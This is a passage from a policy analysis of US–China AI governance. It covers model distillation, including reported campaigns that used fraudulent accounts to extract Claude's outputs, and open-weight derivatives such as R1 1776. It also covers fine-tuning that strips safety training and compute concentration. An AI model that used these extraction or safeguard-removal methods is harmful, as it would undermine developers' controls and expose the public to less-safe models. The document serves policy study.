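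At the chip speed assumed in earlier examples, those 26 minutes of training took about 10^19 FLOP. Alibaba had trained the underlying model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 350,000 times as much. A thousand solutions can't teach a model much new mathematics. More likely, they taught it to make better use of what it had already learned, and s1 was cheap because Alibaba had already paid to train the underlying model.

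DeepSeek had carried out a larger version earlier that month. It trained six small models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its reasoning model. R1 averaged 79.8% on the same competition, and a student with 32 billion weights averaged 72.6%. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight base with reinforcement learning and no teacher, it reached only 47%. The comparison is evidence that a small model can gain more from a good teacher than from its own trial and error.

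However, a high score on one test can be misleading. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% in the mathematics competition, three times the score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But on graduate-level science questions it scored 33.8%, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

### What the student learns

Findings differ on how far a student model's new skills extend beyond its training examples. In *AgentArk* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights learned from a larger one using school maths problems and also improved on a test of truthfulness. Larger students improved at summarising and at questions that require combining several facts. But *Probing to Refine* (2026) found that students had even more trouble with unfamiliar problems than their teachers did.

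A third study, *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), tested whether models find the same problems hard as people do. The correlation with human difficulty was 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for models distilled from it. Before distillation, the correlation for these models was 0.53, so copying R1 made them less like both R1 and people. The researchers think the training overwrote efficient habits that the base models had.

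These experiments used fairly small student models, so they are weak evidence about a company with thousands of chips and millions of answers from a frontier model. But even the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in an April memo that foreign distilled copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

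A model trained on another model's outputs may lack the original's safeguards. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) argues that someone can recover much of a model's ability without the controls its developer built around it. That is certainly true of filters that run on the developer's servers, since they are not part of the model. For behaviour the teacher learned in training, the measurements in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) are mixed. Given harmless prompts, distilled models produced toxic text 20.3% of the time, against 17.7% for comparable models without the reasoning training. They also agreed with stereotypes about twice as often, at 10.5% against 4.9%. But they protected private information better, with a leak rate of 49.7% against 96.5% in one kind of attack. None of these figures covers help with weapons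 or hacking, and a developer who wanted a more compliant student could leave the teacher's refusals out of the training data.

### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026 it sent the House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to hide its activity, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Google and xAI have made similar accusations, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said in written testimony to the House in April.

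The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, but it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by resellers. MiniMax obtained over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The companies concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools.

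Those totals imply different things about the three companies. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to distil R1. Some of its exchanges could have been valuable, because DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, but so few can hardly explain how good its models are. The case against MiniMax is stronger. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

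Even extraction on MiniMax's scale is cheap. If each of its exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, MiniMax collected about 26 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model's output in 2025, they would cost about $390,000. By comparison, renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, according to an optimistic estimate by Heim and Koessler.

In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, Z.ai and the startup StepFun to the three companies Anthropic had named, and called distillation the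 "core" of Chinese AI development.

The advisory is careless in places. Its list of sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after both DeepSeek models. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but they say the extraction took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either source was released. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI publishes its weights under a licence that allows distillation.

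Chinese researchers' own publications are better evidence that the practice is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), showed that military researchers were also training on American models' outputs.

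It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering and data. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company.

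Z.ai's releases after American companies tightened access offer a rough test. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit a conversation's history, which had helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning. Z.ai then missed its November date for releasing GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. But the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-weight model, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If both accounts are right, losing access to American outputs slowed Z.ai's largest project but did not stop its progress.

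### The Chinese reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The spokesman said the accusations lacked evidence and legal basis. He argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones to be copies, and that some already led the world. He also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and noted that nearly 200 American startups had asked to keep their access to Chinese open-source models.

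The point about timing is weak, because a developer can train on a teacher model's answers very quickly. Moonshot had limited time with Fable 5, since Anthropic had switched it off for nearly three of the five weeks before Kimi K3's release on 16 July. But MiniMax took only a day to switch to a new teacher model, and a developer can add the answers at the end of a training run already under way.

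American companies do distil models too. They routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges, and some have trained on the outputs of Chinese models. In 2025 Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron Ultra partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1, then used reinforcement learning to raise its score above R1's on graduate-level science questions. The difference is that DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models without its approval.

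In September the ministry also rejected the joint advisory. It called distillation "a neutral technical approach" and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign to unease about China's AI advances, especially its open-source models.

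Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique but that they were open to acting when it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitment.

### Is distillation illegal?

Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and a customer who violates them breaches a contract. OpenAI can then close the account or sue, but neither is much use against a developer in China that bought access through resellers under other people's names.

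Other areas of American law are poorly suited to stopping developers from training on a model's outputs. Copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, so a model's unaided answer probably has no copyright to infringe. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights the company has in the output.

Trade secret law is more promising. It allows reverse engineering but forbids people to obtain a secret by misrepresentation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an insurance software company sued competitors who had used a program to copy millions of quotes from its public website. An appeals court held that this could count as taking a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote. Anthropic could make a similar argument about millions of answers that a rival collected through false accounts. But nobody has established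 that it works for AI models, and a company that paid for its answers under its own name would have a much better defence. The false accounts could also break fraud laws, but a fraud case would punish the deception rather than the training.

### What Washington has done

So far the American government has mostly issued warnings and advice. The memo of 23 April committed the administration to share information with companies, develop good defensive practice and "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. It was a non-binding policy statement and announced no sanctions, as The Next Web pointed out. In June President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Zhou found that by mid-October Washington had not put any company on the Entity List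 over distillation.

A bill in Congress would go further. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 43 to 0 in April, would give officials 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract American models and the resellers that help them. The government would publish their names, and a committee of officials would vote on whether to restrict exports to them. The president could also choose whether to freeze their assets, which would leave room to bargain. The bill still needs approval from the full House and the Senate.

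The bill as originally written does not declare extraction to be trade secret theft. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American policy institute IAPS, recommends amending it to do so, which would make further sanctions possible. Johnson (2026) reported in October, in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that a separate bipartisan bill would have a federal standards agency write guidance against distillation.

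Sanctions would also affect Americans. Cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to the sanctioned firms, and American businesses that had built products on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could legally continue.

### Should a promise cover access to outputs?

If the two governments limited only training, the leading companies could still sell access to their existing models, and trailing developers could train on the outputs to close much of the gap in the skills they chose to copy. A ban on publishing dangerous weights has the same weakness, because an American company could comply while a startup in a third country trained its own model on the American model's outputs and published the weights. The startup would probably use too little compute to reach a compute threshold.

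A promise might therefore have to cover access to outputs. Each government could require its frontier developers to verify large customers, withhold their models' detailed reasoning and look for linked accounts. Washington's June shutdown of Anthropic's models suggests that it is well placed to do this. American companies would have little reason to resist, because they already want to keep rivals from training on their outputs. In return, Beijing could promise to punish Chinese companies that extract answers through false accounts, which would commit Beijing to what its officials suggested in Chengdu.

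The rules could leave ordinary academic work alone. The s1 group used 1,000 answers and the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers about 5,000, while DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest that Anthropic described, involved more than 150,000 exchanges. A duty to investigate customers who exceed 100,000 exchanges would cover a campaign of that size but not the academic projects. But the campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so companies would have to work out which accounts belonged together, often by sharing information with competitors. Just Security reports that fear of antitrust law limits such cooperation. It suggests official guidance like a 2014 statement in which American regulators assured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks.

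Stricter measures would do more harm. The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company wrongly suspected a hospital or university, the staff there would get worse answers without knowing it. Turning companies' terms of service into law would be worse, because those terms restrict all competitors, including small American ones. Google's terms forbid customers to use Gemini to develop competing models, so even s1 may have breached them. The leading companies themselves trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

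The two governments could reduce these drawbacks by limiting only outputs that teach dangerous skills, such as writing attacks on software. Companies already try to block many such outputs. But a model trained on harmless programming answers also gets better at finding flaws in programs, so a narrow rule would slow the spread of hacking ability without preventing it.

Access rules also work only if the teacher model's weights are closed. Anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.3 privately, collect as many answers as they like, and record the full probabilities that the original distillation method used. Z.ai could not detect or stop this. According to an analysis cited by Just Security, abilities that a few Chinese laboratories extracted from American models are already reaching others through open-weight releases. A startup can therefore acquire some of Claude's abilities indirectly, without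 an Anthropic account.

For open-weight developers, a fixed limit on the dangerous abilities of any model they publish would be more reliable than a promise that depends on proving distillation. The limit would apply whether or not a model was distilled. Washington and Beijing can't agree on whether Moonshot distilled Fable, so a promise that required such proof could fail at the first accusation.

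## Who answers for modified copies of a released model?

Usually nobody has to answer to a government for a modified copy of a released model before the person who modified it publishes it. The EU and California tie a developer's duties to large amounts of training compute, and most modifiers use very little. Neither Washington nor Beijing can promise restraint on behalf of modifiers, who may live anywhere and whose copies nobody can recall. A promise about open-weight models therefore has to bind the original developer before release.

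### How people make a derivative

The most familiar method is fine-tuning, in which someone continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. This can change every weight. A cheaper method leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software adds to them. For a block of weights W with d rows and d columns, the adapter consists of two narrow tables, B with r columns and A with r rows:

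W′ = W + B × A

A weight matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 64 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 256,000. Training the adapter takes much less memory than training the matrix, and its maker can post it as a small file.

Other derivatives involve no training. A quantised copy stores each weight less precisely so the model fits on cheaper hardware, and a merged model combines the weights of several models.

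Fine-tuning is cheap for the same reason s1 was: the base model's developer has already paid for the expensive part.

### How many there are

Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the site and 82,506 of Google's models. The Qwen total was 2.6 times Meta's, so Meta had about 58,000. Users were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

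An undated table on Hugging Face gives more detail. Its Qwen total falls between the company's March and August counts. These are some of the largest entries, with Meta's two accounts combined:

| Developer of the base model | Country | Derivatives | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Quantised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 134,553 | 28,908 | 94,320 | 9,564 |
| Google | United States | 74,703 | 32,433 | 38,865 | 3,187 |
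| Meta | United States | 52,934 | 33,112 | 14,849 | 4,028 |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | 38,823 | 812 | 37,779 | 211 |
| OpenAI | United States | 16,596 | 12,304 | 3,592 | 672 |
| Mistral | France | 13,554 | 4,388 | 5,974 | 2,116 |
| DeepSeek | China | 7,439 | 3,131 | 2,100 | 1,748 |

The full table covers 20 accounts and about 424,000 derivatives. A third of the derivatives are based on models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and about 42% on models from American developers other than Hugging Face. The people who modified them could be anywhere, and many belong to no company. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

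The number of modified Qwen models depends heavily on what counts as one. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were over 300,000. None of these counts can include copies that people keep private, and someone who modifies a model to commit a crime has little reason to post it.

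Far fewer developers make base models than make derivatives. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* looked only at derivatives with more than five downloads and found them increasingly concentrated on Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek models. Four of those five families come from China or the United States. The two governments could therefore influence most derivatives by reaching a handful of companies, but only before those companies release their models.

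### Why neither government can promise for the modifiers

In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai published joint guidance on open weights, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that after release the developer can't see who is using the model or trace misuse to its source. If the developer fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

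Even deleting the original model does little to remove its copies and derivatives. In August 2024 the American company Runway removed its models from Hugging Face, including a popular version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Other users posted copies, and the Hugging Face table still lists 3,334 derivatives of two Runway models.

Released weights do not include the filters on the developer's own service, and people can undo a model's safety training by training the model further, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records could publish a less safe copy without knowing it.

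They add that modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This is somewhat reassuring for a government with good intelligence on such groups. But if one of them posts its modified copy online, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run it.

### R1 1776

Beijing's content rules did not keep DeepSeek's R1 model censored after its release. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The model avoided politically sensitive questions or answered them with the official Chinese position. On 18 February, Perplexity released R1 1776, a version modified to remove this censorship.

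Perplexity had experts identify about 300 topics that R1 might censor, according to eWeek. It then trained the model further to answer questions about them openly, using about 40,000 prompts, according to *R1 1776* on There's AI For That. When researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 repeated China's claim to the island, while the modified version discussed possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

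Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, judged by human annotators and language models. Perplexity reports that the modified model would discuss the censored subjects and kept its reasoning ability. The company was testing its own product, but the Taiwan example alone shows a clear change.

Perplexity trained much of the censorship out of DeepSeek's R1 in a month. The resulting model, R1 1776, did not break the Chinese rules, which cover only services offered to the public in China, and DeepSeek's own chatbot could go on following them. Beijing could hardly assure Washington that a released model's refusal to help with hacking would last longer than R1's censorship did.

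Given the First Amendment, Washington couldn't have promised to stop Perplexity either.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the "provider" of the new version, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

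DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a third is about 1.1 × 10^24. If each of Perplexity's 40,000 examples was 5,000 tokens long, they came to 200 million tokens. R1 uses 37 billion weights at a time, so one pass through the examples would have taken:

6 × 37 billion × 200 million ≈ 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/25,000 of the amount that would make Perplexity a provider. Even ten passes would have reached only 1/2,500 of that amount. To reach the one-third threshold, Perplexity would have had to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens.

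If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Perplexity's estimated compute is far below both.

A modifier whose changes meet the test usually has to document only the modification and the data used to make it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the test. Its *General FAQ* presents the high bar as a way to let developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

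That rule is sensible for a company teaching a model to handle insurance claims, but it is a poor way to find dangerous copies because removing a safeguard takes very little compute. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could argue that a small change with a large effect on systemic risk also makes the modifier a provider. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

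When a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the European Commission treats the developer, not the host, as the model's provider. The developer can avoid that role by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. A company that then builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead. A Chinese developer could use this exclusion to leave its European customers responsible.

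### How California counts later training

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law adds the compute used for later fine-tuning or modification to the original training compute. Suppose a base model took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and a second company adds 10^25 FLOP. The new model passes California's threshold of 10^26, even though the company added only about a tenth of the original compute, well below the EU's one-third threshold. R1 1776 stays far below California's threshold because its fine-tuning added almost nothing to V3's total.

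Because the count is cumulative, a student who used a single chip to fine-tune a model already above the threshold would produce a copy whose total also exceeded 10^26. On a literal reading, the student might become a "frontier developer". The practical effect would be small, since the student would earn far too little to face the law's penalties. Latham & Watkins notes that the law imposes no downstream liability on developers.

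An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have kept the original developer responsible for lightly modified copies. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill counted removing a model's safeguards as a modification. It treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself passed a compute threshold. Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

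SB 1047 would have given developers a strong reason to find out what others could do with their weights before publishing them. Critics objected that a developer can't control what strangers do with its weights, and that a small company might stop publishing rather than accept the risk. A duty to test likely modifications before release would meet much of that objection, because the developer would be responsible for the quality of its tests, not for everything that happened afterwards.

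### Hosting sites, licences and cloud services

Hosting sites sometimes remove modified models. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on posts from 4chan's political message board and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, which restricted access and then disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

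A takedown can also just move models to another site. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. The news site 404 Media reported in July that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of the site's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, so a host could screen for casual misuse fairly efficiently by testing only those. This would do little against a rarely downloaded but dangerous copy, which might need only one determined user to cause harm.

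Licences are an even weaker control. MoClaw, a company blog, found that 71.5% of Hugging Face's top 1,000 models have permissive licences, which usually put few limits on use. Meta's Llama licence is stricter and forbids military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the weights back.

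A restrictive licence is more useful against a company that sells products and can be sued. The European Commission allows a developer's licence to prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety without losing the AI Act's open-source exemptions, provided the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate.

Cloud companies can refuse to run a modified model for their customers. This matters most for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need 1.4 terabytes, or at least eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 32 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card, so its user doesn't need a cloud company.

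### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to build safeguards into model weights that survive further training. Most are added after the model has learned the dangerous material, which makes them fragile. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. The best methods for making a model "unlearn" something withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

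Developers can instead leave the material out of the training data from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full data. For the others, they first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

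The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. They also withstood hostile fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But that attack took only 17 hours on two chips and used about 0.055% of the original training tokens, a six-hundredth of the amount that would make the attacker a provider under the EU's rule.

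Filtering limits what a model knows, but it can't stop the model from using information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well again. A safeguard added after training helped, but no defence held against the strongest combined attack. The tests used factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability and didn't measure whether anyone could make a weapon.

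In a successor study, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering. They trained models with up to 1 billion weights, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents to take one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

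They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to restore the model to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

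The rising ratio is encouraging because the models that worry governments are far larger, but the protection is still tiny in absolute terms. Training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or roughly half a minute on one chip at the speed assumed in earlier examples. On medical exam questions, the method's advantage over a more precise form of filtering disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. The suppressed model was also somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to preserve.

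The two experiments give very different figures for filtering alone, partly because O'Brien's group measured answers to questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text. A government that wrote "resistant to modification" into a promise would have to specify which test it means.

Filtering may also work for specialised models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at handling viral proteins but no worse at handling others. The paper calls robust safeguards for open-weight models an unsolved problem.

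Hacking knowledge will probably be harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good programming assistant, but much of the skill needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it.

### What a promise would have to require before release

Filtering and suppression are possible only during training, and no later safeguard reliably survives modification. A government that wants to limit what modified copies can do therefore has to act before the original developer releases the model. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that testing should use stricter warning levels for open weights, because the developer can't add protection later.

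The developer would have to test what a modifier could make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and not just turn off its filters, as DeepSeek plans to. The two governments could agree on a budget for these tests, such as 1% of the original training compute. For a model like V3, that is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly 750 times the estimate for R1 1776 and which a thousand chips could complete in about a day. If the modified model exceeded the agreed limit on dangerous ability, the developer could not publish the weights.

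The limit would need a margin, because some modifiers would have more than 1% to spend and others would find better methods after the release. It should also apply to companies that publish large derivatives. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion weights are built on Chinese models. If an American company raised a permitted Chinese model above the limit and published it, Washington would know whom to hold responsible.

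Either government could promise only to try to restrain hobbyists and anonymous modifiers, such as by ordering hosts to remove dangerous copies and prosecuting people who misuse them. The same is true of new derivatives of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and every other model that is already public, because it is too late to require tests before those models are released.

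## Does the concentration of chips and cloud computing make a promise enforceable?

The concentration of chips makes a promise about large training runs enforceable, at least for a few years. It gives governments almost no control over the release of models, because publishing weights takes no AI chips. It also gives them little control over use, because one person can run or modify a published model on a few chips. Even for training, neither government has published a rule that requires chip owners to report large runs by domestic developers.

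### Many developers, few owners

The Chinese government counts more than 6,200 AI companies. Officials could not track what each one trains, but they may not need to, because very few own enough chips for a large training run.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips worldwide with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI calculates these H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips.

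Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about a million, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China illegally in 2024. That would add usefully to China's million, but it is very small compared with Google's 5 million.

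How many owners matter depends on the size of run that a promise forbids. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, then a run of C operations that lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) requires:

chips = C ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6)

A reasonable starting price for renting an H100 is $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% this year, which would bring that price to $2.60. The table also gives the number of chips needed if they are Google's newer TPUv7, which can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. The last column shows how many runs of each size China's million H100-equivalents could support at once.

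| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | TPUv7s for 90 days | Rent for the H100s | Most Chinese owners possible, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 140 | $1.8 million | 3,100 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 1,400 | $18 million | 310 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 14,000 | $180 million | 31 |

At the old price of $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, twice what Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 using an optimistic assumption. Renting TPUv7s would save money only if each cost less than about $6 an hour. These figures cover only one successful run. Developers first use a lot of computing for experiments, and in 2024 OpenAI used more of its research computing for experiments than for final training runs.

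The real number of owners is smaller than the figure in the last column, because some companies own far more than one lot. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Chinese officials would have had to deal with at most about 31 companies, few enough to summon to one meeting. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would require a register and some inspectors. At 10^24 FLOP, the number of possible owners is half the number of AI companies in the country, so knowing who owns enough chips would no longer narrow the search much.

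Renting lets more people train a large model, but it also makes them easier to find, because the cloud provider knows how many chips each customer is using. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, a startup would have to spend about $2.5 billion to own enough chips for a 10^26 training run, so it would much rather rent them for $180 million.

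### Horinger and Colossus 2

Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The gap in electricity is smaller. The computers at Huawei's Horinger site can draw 170 megawatts and Colossus 2's about 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). China can build power stations, but its chips do much less computing per watt, so Horinger needs 18% as much power as Colossus 2 to provide 7% as much computing.

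Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, that has about 123,000 H100-equivalents and may belong to ByteDance. Epoch AI expects the site to have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027.

These sites are small by American standards but large enough to matter for a promise. If Huawei's chips did as much useful work as their ratings suggest, Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days and the Ulanqab site in 24. Colossus 2 would need two and a half days. The Chinese figures are optimistic, since DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips in 2025 kept failing, but Beijing still could not honestly argue that its companies were unable to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

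Two published treaty proposals, however, contain a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s. Neither Inner Mongolian site has half that many, whereas Colossus 2 could reach it in under a month. For now, such a ceiling would bind almost only American companies.

China's chip shortage should last for some years. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to their processors, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's output of computing power will be roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028. This scarcity makes a Chinese promise about training easier to keep,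 because the few companies with chips are easy to identify and reluctant to lend them out.

### How a cloud company could enforce a limit

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they already use banks against money laundering and airlines against hijacking. A bank has to check who its customers are, keep records, report suspicious payments and sometimes freeze an account. A cloud company could do the equivalent for AI, and there are far fewer cloud companies with enough chips than banks.

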